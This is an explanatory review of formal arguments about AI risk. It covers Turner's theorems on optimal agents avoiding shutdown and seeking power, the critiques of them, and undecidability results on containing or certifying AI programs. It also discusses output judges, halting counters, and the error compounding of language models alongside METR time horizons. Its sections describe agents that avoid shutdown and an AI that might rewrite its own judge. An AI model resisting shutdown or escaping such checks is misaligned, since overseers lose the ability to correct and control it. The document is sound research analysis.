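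The proof relies on symmetry, so it doesn't require listing every case. If we swap the rewards of X and Y, every order that favours A turns into one that favours B: 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, and 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2. No two orders turn into the same one, so A can't be ahead in more orders than B. The swap works because the options after B contain a copy of the options after A. B is ahead in strictly more orders because it also offers Z.

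"Most reward functions" therefore has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues use "orbit" for the set of reward functions produced by reassigning one function's rewards to the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many functions as the alternative is. This allows ties. If the action also offers a useful extra option, the theorem guarantees that it is optimal for strictly more functions than the alternative in at least one orbit, though not necessarily in all of them.

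To apply this to shutdown, the analyst models shutdown as a single end state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle permanently in other states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to end up in one of those. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

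Now suppose that training makes X the best end state in 80 per cent of the objectives it produces, and Y and Z in 10 per cent each. The agent then takes action A 80 per cent of the time, so the tendency reverses. The theorem still applies, because Turner and colleagues proved it for probability distributions over reward functions as well as for single reward functions. The orbit of this distribution has three members, in which training favours X, Y and Z respectively. B is optimal 20 per cent of the time if training favours X, and 90 per cent of the time if it favours Y or Z. Two of the three members therefore favour B, as the theorem requires, but the actual training process corresponds to the third, which favours A.

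### Checking the conditions

Critics on AI safety forums raised several conditions they thought readers were missing. One complained that a reader had to work through about twenty definitions to find out which environments the theorems covered. The published paper contains most of these conditions, but some appear only in the formal statements or late in the discussion.

Turner and colleagues write, correctly, that their theorems can apply to random environments, so it is easy to miss that randomness usually breaks one of the conditions. The options after one action must contain an exact copy of the options after the other, including how often the agent visits each state. One critic imagined a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. No way of playing can then guarantee a particular final screen, so none of the living player's options matches the certainty of "game over", and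 the result about shutdown doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet, but their abstract mentions only "certain environmental symmetries".

The tendency may survive where the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose that one time in ten the agent at the junction lands in the end state it didn't choose. When X is worth 2, going for the 3 is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so B is still optimal in four orders out of six. If a coin toss decides between Y and Z, however, the agent can expect only their average, so A is better in two orders, B is better in two, and the other two are ties. Turner expected that environments with almost the right symmetry would show almost the same tendency, but the published paper leaves the question to future work.

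Critics warned that the theorems may not apply if the agent can go round in circles, but this is only partly right. The published version treats a cycle as one more place to end up, and its main example contains several. The difficulty arises when one action leads to a cycle that has no match among the other action's options. Suppose A leads to a loop in which the agent must alternate between two states forever, and B leads to a thousand separate end states. The loop yields the average of two rewards, while each end state yields only one reward, so there is no match. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though the best of a thousand rewards will usually beat the average of two.

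Whether actions are reversible matters most for claims about gathering resources. If an agent can pick up a key and put it down again, it can reach the same final destinations either way, so a count of destinations doesn't favour picking it up. Turner and colleagues also proved that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, the states' power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. They therefore suggest applying the results to irreversible choices between one set of destinations and another. Shutdown fits because the model makes it permanent, so an office assistant that people switch back on every morning would need a different model.

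The agent must also be patient. The abstract mentions that the result about larger sets of end states is for agents "maximizing average reward", and the example shows why this matters. Suppose the junction pays nothing and γ is 0.5. The agent reaches Y or Z a step later than it would reach X, which halves their value. B is then optimal only when X is worth 1, in two orders out of six. (Turner and colleagues have another theorem that holds for any discount rate, but it requires a closer match between the two actions' options, and they describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.)

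The requirement of optimal behaviour is stated in the paper's title, but it is a demanding one. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine a state where half the actions lead to one ending and half to another, and a second state with three endings, two of which can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more power in the second state. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more choice in the first state.

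The paper also states the condition that causes the most trouble, which is that every member of an orbit counts equally. A footnote says that some members may be more likely than others in practice, and the discussion adds that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But readers can easily take "most reward functions" to mean "most agents that people will build", and the 80 per cent example shows how much the two can differ.

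The result also depends on how the analyst divides the world into states, which the theorem takes as given. One critic proposed adding a log of all past actions to the description of each state. This changes neither the agent nor the world, but every sequence of actions now leads to a different state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, no choice then leaves it with more options than any other. Turner replied that people specify fairly simple reward functions, which don't grade entire histories one by one. The critic agreed that the log makes no difference where an agent can permanently lose its influence, as in a permanent shutdown.

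### How Turner's claims changed

Turner first presented the work as showing, roughly, that optimal agents head for the states with the most power. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the published paper, and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a mistake in that interpretation. Suppose college leads to two careers, while trade school leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers available. If each career's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3. But two times in three the best career requires college, so it is better to go there directly. Trade school is therefore the optimal first step only one time in three, despite giving more power.

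Turner softened his claims in response, writing that the theorem was less suggestive than he had thought. The published paper has an appendix proving that seeking power can be a detour. The second version of the paper included a theorem that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. In the published version this is only a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues add that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

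In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their argument instead needs the agent to be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. For example, suppose action A leads to X, and action B leads to Y or Z. An agent picks the best of the three outcomes 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random. When Y or Z is best, it takes B with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. When X is best, it takes A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. The agent is far from optimal, but it still favours B under four of the six possible rankings of the outcomes. An agent that always takes A is not retargetable, because changing its rewards does not affect what it does.

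This makes the theorem apply to many more agents, but its conclusion is still about most settings, with each setting counted equally. Turner and Tadepalli suggested, explicitly as speculation, that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power.

Turner later became much more critical of the original work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that had introduced the results to AI safety researchers, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. He thought the 2022 paper handled reward functions more realistically.

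### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers whether the theorems support the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He separates three increasingly strong claims that people tend to confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

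Turner's theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad calls the move from there to catastrophe "premise shifting". He is right that the theorems don't justify this move, and the published paper connects the two with little more than a conjecture. But the objection matters less to someone deciding whether to reject a design. If the system is required to accept shutdown, a sound argument that it would avoid shutdown is enough to reject it, whatever else it might do.

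Such an argument is harder to get from the theorems because they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, a feature Thorstad calls "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Thorstad finds the same problem in an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. They proved that the agent will draw resources from a region whenever it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. For example, suppose nothing that happens in the region where people live can change the agent's score by more than 5, and the region's resources would add 8 elsewhere. The agent then takes them. But the designers choose how much weight each region gets, and with enough weight on the human region, the agent would prefer to bring resources in.

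Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected the agent to rearrange the human region to suit itself even then, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's are unrelated to them. Turner and colleagues similarly wrote that designers may find it hard to specify reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Both claims may be true, but they are about how well people can design and train AI, and the theorems provide no evidence about that.

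Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat the agent as a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning (training by reward). This seems his weakest objection, because an optimal policy specifies only the agent's actions, which the agent could choose by any kind of reasoning, however sophisticated. The objection is stronger against the assumption that everything the agent wants can be written as rewards attached to states.

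A related objection is that the agents in the theorems have no morality, whereas existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. But Thorstad himself distinguishes understanding from motivation, and an agent could understand that people object to something without caring. He thinks anyone who expects such an agent should argue for it, and the theorems don't contain that argument.

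Thorstad's most inventive objection is that designers could easily remove the threat. They could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and there are two end states outside it, a randomly placed highest reward falls in Dreamland eight times in ten. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then the threat has a simple solution. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but points out that anyone who gives it can no longer predict what agents want by counting states.

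The best reply is probably that outcomes outside shutdown, such as a cured patient and a finished bridge, differ in ways that matter to many goals. That is plausible, but it rests on a judgement about what agents are likely to value, which the theorems don't provide.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad keeps the objections about premise shifting and Dreamland and adds another, "motivational inertness". He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2. Most ways of reassigning those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. Counting the reassignments would be informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with the reassigned values. Thorstad doubts this for agents that are good at learning values and have been reasonably trained. He uses his own values as an example, with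 helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways of reassigning those numbers favour a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion but would not make him more likely to commit one.

Training sometimes produces goals that nobody intended. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence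 that it understands the problem with the plan, but much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act while pursuing a goal over a long period.

### What the theorems still support

The agents in the theorems' model have no fear of death or urge to dominate, but many of them still avoid shutdown because they value some other outcome more. The theorems therefore answer one common objection to worrying about shutdown, that the worry comes from attributing human instincts to machines.

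The theorems also indicate what to expect from an objective chosen without regard to shutdown. If shutdown and 999 other end states are all equally likely to be best, shutdown is best in only one case in a thousand. Training would have to raise that proportion above one half before the agent accepted shutdown more often than not. Whether it does depends on the training. If designers had good evidence that training makes shutdown the best outcome in 99 per cent of cases, adding another thousand end states to the model would be no reason to doubt that evidence.

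An analyst therefore needs further evidence to reject a design using the theorems. The original version requires that the system plan almost optimally over a long period, that shutdown be permanent, and that the system's other options include a match for shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's version relaxes the planning requirement. With either version, the analyst also needs some reason to think that training won't favour objectives for which shutdown is best. A designer can make the theorem inapplicable by changing one of these conditions, for example by making the system care only about the next few minutes, but this wouldn't show that the system accepts shutdown.

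## Theorems about every possible program

The power-seeking theorems apply only to agents that meet certain conditions. Arguments from undecidability need far fewer conditions, because they treat an AI system as a computer program. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Whether a program will ever do harm is undecidable, and some researchers conclude from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI.

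### From halting to harm

The best-known undecidable question is whether a program will eventually stop, which computer scientists call the halting problem. Running a program can show that it stops, but a program that has been running for a year might still stop later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program.

Suppose somebody had such an algorithm. They could use it to write a program G that reads the code of any program and predicts whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. G then runs forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When G receives its own code, it does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm is wrong about G.

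Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this result to harm. They imagined a checker that takes a program and its input and reports whether running the program will harm people. To show that no checker can be right every time, they described a program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

1. It runs another program T on an input I, isolated from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anybody.
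2. If T stops, it carries out an instruction that harms people.

HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops. We could use a checker that was always right about HaltHarm to determine, for any T and I, whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, makes the same point about almost any kind of behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers what a program does, not how it is written. Anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states,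 or whether a program's text contains a particular harmful instruction. A program without that instruction can't carry it out, so a fact about the text can sometimes guarantee the behaviour that people care about.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that every checker gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for some program and input. A particular design may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove that it is. For example, a program that prints the date and stops is safe, and this is easy to prove.

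Even a design that can run any program may have a simple safety proof. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any computation and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. But a machine could meet both conditions without ever running the harmful instruction. For example, a fixed filter might delete that instruction from any code users send before the machine runs it. HaltHarm would be harmless on this machine, whether or not T stops.

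Their definition of containment is also demanding. A control strategy must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. Switching the machine off permanently would protect everybody but wouldn't count as containment, because it would also prevent harmless actions. The theorem rules out a checker that makes no errors, but it leaves open a cautious one that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones.

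If the harmful act is a recognisable instruction, a monitor could let HaltHarm run and intercept the instruction when it comes, without having to predict it. Such a monitor may be very hard to build because real-world harms aren't labelled, but that difficulty is unrelated to the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They wrote that, at best, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. They also observed that we use smartphones every day although nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubted the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but said computability theory couldn't answer the question.

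They were more dismissive of formal verification, which proves properties of restricted classes of programs. They thought it would be useless for superintelligence because the programmers would use a language that can express any computation, and because the machine would take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, since people routinely write easily checked programs in such languages. The second is stronger, because a proof about a machine that acts in the world depends on an accurate model of the world.

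Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, the simple machines that run longest before stopping for a given number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case by proving that the longest run that ends is 47,176,870 steps. The proof, written in the proof assistant Coq, decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. A question with no general solution can therefore have a complete solution for a large, well-defined class. But the effort can grow very quickly with size. The six-state record that Alfonseca and colleagues reported is more than 10^36534 steps.

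Some researchers still draw much stronger conclusions from undecidability. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim a "mathematical proof of the inevitability of misalignment". They argue that perfect alignment is unattainable because nobody can fully predict the behavior of a sufficiently expressive AI. They conclude that people should instead let diverse AI agents counterbalance one another. But a property that no algorithm can check in every system may still hold in many systems, and may be provable for some of them. The paper's experiments, ten ethical debates between language models, don't answer this objection. They found that open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones.

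### A gatekeeper and a safe

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, determines more precisely what a checker can establish. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper with perfect knowledge of the rules and unlimited time decides from the code whether each one may run. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately: a program must never open a certain safe, its published report must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every customer.

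The gatekeeper must back each verdict with a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in finite time. If a program opens the safe, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes, since anyone can run the program for that long and watch. If a program never opens the safe, no finite run is enough, because the program might open it at the next step.

Other kinds of certificate can't cover every safe program either. If they could, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether some program T stops, we would write a program that runs T and then opens the safe, and run it while searching for a certificate that it is safe. The safe would open if T stops, and a certificate would turn up if it doesn't. The table gives the results for all three rules.

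| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but it can take about T steps |

Confidentiality is harder to check than safety because the gatekeeper has to compare two runs, one for each version of the secret. A leak is obvious if the runs publish different words in the same place. But if one run has published a line and the other nothing, the silent run may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may just be slow. It is also hard to check that a program answers every customer, because a program that has answered a thousand may ignore the next one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

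Programs that are hard to certify can be short and readable. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. No exception exists below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test that people could run, but at present nobody can certify that it is safe.

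A gatekeeper can't fix this by adding more rules. For any reliable set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified the program, it would open the safe, and the rules would be wrong. Reliable rules therefore never certify it, so it never opens the safe. This makes it a safe program that the rules fail to certify. The program is only slightly longer than the rules. In one simulation, Pérez-Acle built such programs for four certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its certifier. These programs aren't useful, since they only search forever for a certificate, so the theorem doesn't show that reliable rules must exclude any useful program.

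Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can confirm a requirement exactly when a finite record of a program's visible actions can show that it has been met, whatever the program does later. A gatekeeper can therefore confirm that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never opens the safe". Pérez-Acle advises people who want certificates to ask for something the program visibly does. This helps only if the visible act is what they care about or a good guide to it, since a program can publish its signed statement and then open the safe.

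### Deadlines and lists

Real systems often limit how long a program may run. With a limit of T steps, all three rules become decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and observe what it does. Deciding the rule about customers also requires a limit on the number of customers.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a related paper about agents that use tools, describes a time-limited check as decidable "precisely because it is not behavioral". Two programs that do exactly the same things at different speeds can get different verdicts, and the check misses dangerous programs that are too slow to be caught within the limit.

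Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can reliably judge every program from its code faster than by running it. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's checking procedure on itself. If the verdict is "permitted", the program opens the safe, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. Suppose the budget T is 1,024 steps and the gatekeeper reaches a verdict after 513. The program then has plenty of time to do the opposite, and in Pérez-Acle's simulation it opened the safe at step 515. A gatekeeper that is always correct must therefore take so long that the program runs out of time before it can act on the verdict, which means using the whole budget, up to a constant factor.

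Nayebi found a similar contrast for corrigibility. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary agent, such as one whose values an attacker has overwritten, will ever violate corrigibility. Over a finite horizon, however, a randomised check can answer this in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is compatible with Pérez-Acle's bound if the size includes the number of steps in the horizon, since running a program for T steps takes time proportional to T.

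Pérez-Acle proposes a better option for a gatekeeper who doesn't need a verdict on every program, which is to divide the safe programs into those the gatekeeper must admit and those the gatekeeper may reject. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that includes every obligatory program and no forbidden one. For example, a list of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it is easy to check, and every program on it obeys all three rules.

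Some existing systems work this way. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits an extension program only if it can prove that the program is safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the receiving computer can check. Both reject some safe programs, and a crude list can reject many. Pérez-Acle tested the simplest list, which admits only programs that don't contain the forbidden instruction, on every possible machine of a few small sizes. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A more careful list would admit more of them, because any machine this small can be classified exactly.

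Whether a list is good enough depends on what people need the programs to do. No list will work if they need every safe program, but a suitable one may well exist if they need only payroll calculations and file transfers. The impossibility theorem gives no reason to doubt that.

### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also measured how often a simple time-limited test misses unsafe programs. The simulation generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran each for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 per cent of those with 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed only two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe programs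 typically opened the safe between the second and sixth step.

However long it ran, the test for confidentiality wrongly failed up to 0.37 per cent of the programs that kept the secret. The programs it wrongly failed published the same endless report in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against the program designed to contradict it. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time. They included one that ran the program for half the budget, one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the code, and one that flipped a coin. (The checker that forbade everything was wrong because its opponent then did nothing. That is a false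 rejection, and for a cautious gatekeeper it does no damage.)

Pérez-Acle's conclusion that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical" holds for these random programs, but ordinary software is different. A payroll program may do nothing important until the end of the month, though it isn't adversarial. A program also doesn't need to contain a copy of the checker to outlast a short test. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs counts down from a chosen number before it acts. If it starts from 100, it acts at step 203, so a 128-step test would pass it.

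Pérez-Acle cautions that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave or how common hostile programs are, and that a different way of generating programs would give different rates. The theorems don't give a probability of harm. Real harm is much harder to define than opening the safe, which is precisely specified. The bound on the resources a checker needs applies only to checkers that are right about every program, so it doesn't limit average resource use or cover checkers that sometimes decline to answer.

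### Machines that always halt

A developer doesn't have to build an arbitrary program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check every AI, but argue that people should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. Above all, they want systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so a checker can in principle try them all and use a "judge", a function that accepts or rejects each output, to decide whether the network always behaves acceptably.

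The limit on input length is essential. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting also makes other properties decidable, but this fails if a program has infinitely many possible inputs. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. For any computation, there is a program that takes a number n and outputs 1 if the computation stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program always halts. But it outputs 0 for every n exactly when the computation never stops, so a checker that could always tell whether such a program outputs only 0 would solve the halting problem.

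Even with inputs of fixed length, the check may take far too long. A system that reads ten characters of 8 bits each has 2^80 possible inputs, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, in contrast to the 2^1,000,000 states of a machine with one megabit of memory. Checking every input to the ten-character system would therefore reach that limit even if each took one step.

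Pérez-Acle's bound on the computing resources needed to check finite machines raises the same worry. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it is repeating itself and never will. The question is therefore decidable, but a checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of these programs. With 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps. The checker also needs roughly as much memory as the largest programs it judges, or more. Melo and colleagues themselves say that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one.

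The bound is less damaging to their proposal than it looks, because it applies to checkers that must handle every program of a given size. The program that makes checking so hard has to run the checker on itself, which a restricted design may be unable to do. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers can't run a checker that needs more calculations than the network performs. The bound shows that limiting memory or running time isn't enough to make checking practical, but some restricted designs could still be easy to check. Designers would need restrictions that also make the proofs easier, which is the purpose of building from proven parts.

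Melo and colleagues also propose checking outputs during use instead of checking inputs in advance. The judge examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one. If the model always halts, the system releases only outputs that the judge accepts. This takes extra computation, and somebody still has to define the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main difficulty.

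The guarantee can fail when developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. Each run of the model halts, but the loop may not, and the judge was only designed to assess one output at a time. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or a utility function with a penalty that grows as the system runs until it exceeds any reward for continuing. The counter is safer, because a utility function only makes stopping the best option, and a system that plans badly or has learned a different goal might continue anyway. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting only makes alignment possible to check, and that a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

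Gumbau Mezquita objects that their restriction gives a guarantee for only one fixed system, while an advanced AI might rewrite itself into another. The objection draws on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. This limit would apply to a guarantee that covered any finite machine the AI might become. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

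That conclusion is too strong if part of the system stays fixed. If an AI can rewrite everything except the judge and the counter, the judge still examines every output and the counter still stops the AI, whatever it becomes. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts protective layers of this kind as a sacrifice of generality or exactness, but many developers would accept it. The objection is much stronger if the AI can rewrite the judge too.

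### Three questions to ask of a system

Pérez-Acle offers three questions for deciding whether the impossibility theorem applies to a given system:

1. Can the agent submit programs that carry out any possible computation, however long they take to run?
2. Is the rule about the program's observable behaviour, and not about its text?
3. Must every rule come with evidence that a machine can check?

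The theorem applies if all three answers are yes. If running time is limited, the relevant result is the one about how much computation checking takes.

Suppose the office assistant writes scripts that sort files and pay invoices, and the company stops every script after an hour. The answer to the first question is then no, so the company can check each script, though in the worst case this may take about as long as running it. If the company also bans the payment command from every script, it can enforce that rule by searching the text. If it only needs to test a sample of scripts, it doesn't need a certificate for each one, so the answer to the third question is no.

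Even if the answer to all three questions were yes, the theorem would show only that no gatekeeper can approve every safe script and no unsafe one. That wouldn't be enough to reject the assistant. An analyst would also have to show that the scripts the company needs don't fit on any checkable list.

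## Possible and likely failures of language models

Undecidability results apply to programs in general and give no probability of harm. Other arguments are specifically about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and then picks one. Some researchers have concluded that such systems can never be reliable or safe. How well their arguments support that conclusion depends on whether they show that a failure is possible, frequent, or unavoidable in use.

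### Errors that accumulate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun told a seminar at New York University that language models "are not controllable", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His argument is short. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.37, and at 5,000 tokens it is below 0.01 (the numbers are illustrative). LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but thought that only a model that didn't write token by token could remove the problem. (A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his posts.)

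Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the errors of real systems are independent and impossible to correct. If a model makes an error once every 1,000 tokens, and the model or a program that checks its work fixes 99 per cent of these errors, only one token in 100,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and a 1,000-token answer is right with probability 0.99.

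A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning in writing can make a wrong estimate, revise it and still reach the right answer. A defender of the formula could reply that the set of correct answers can include ones with a corrected mistake, so such an answer never left that set. This reply keeps the formula but changes e to the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, which nobody can estimate by counting wrong words.

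The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Suppose a model never errs on nine questions in ten and has an error rate of 0.01 per token on the tenth. Its average rate is 0.001, but it gets 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers right, instead of the 37 per cent that independent errors at that rate would give.

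If each token has a fixed chance e of introducing a lasting error, the chance that an answer is right falls exponentially with its length, but the length at which answers become unreliable depends on e. Half the answers are right at about 0.69/e tokens, which is 693 tokens if e is 0.001 and 69,300 if e is 0.00001. The value of e also doesn't have to stay the same throughout an answer. If the chance of a lasting error at the i-th token were 0.001/i², an answer of any length would be right with probability above 0.998. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that e can't fall far enough for the lengths people need. The formula can't support that claim, because e is one of its inputs.

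### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how the success rate of AI agents falls as tasks get longer. These agents are language models that can use tools and act over many steps. METR measures a task's length by the time it takes people instead of by tokens. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time.

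Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fits these results about as well as METR's own curve. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. An agent with a half-life of h minutes completes a task of t minutes with probability 2^(−t/h), so it succeeds half the time when t equals h. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula predicts that it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that it would reach that rate on 15-minute tasks. For 99 per cent success, the formula limits it to tasks of less than a minute.

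Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That supports LeCun on the shape of the curve. But METR had also found that horizons were doubling every seven months, which Ord explained by a failure rate that halves over the same period, so the curve can be exponential even while e keeps falling.

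The horizons have kept growing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent, which would still leave Opus 4.5 above 250 minutes. On Ord's formula, the failure rate per minute fell by about three quarters between the two models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

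These figures don't carry over directly to other work. In the 2025 suite, a computer could score every task, the agents didn't have to deal with other agents, and resource limits were lax. A time horizon also doesn't measure safety, because failing a task is not the same as causing harm.

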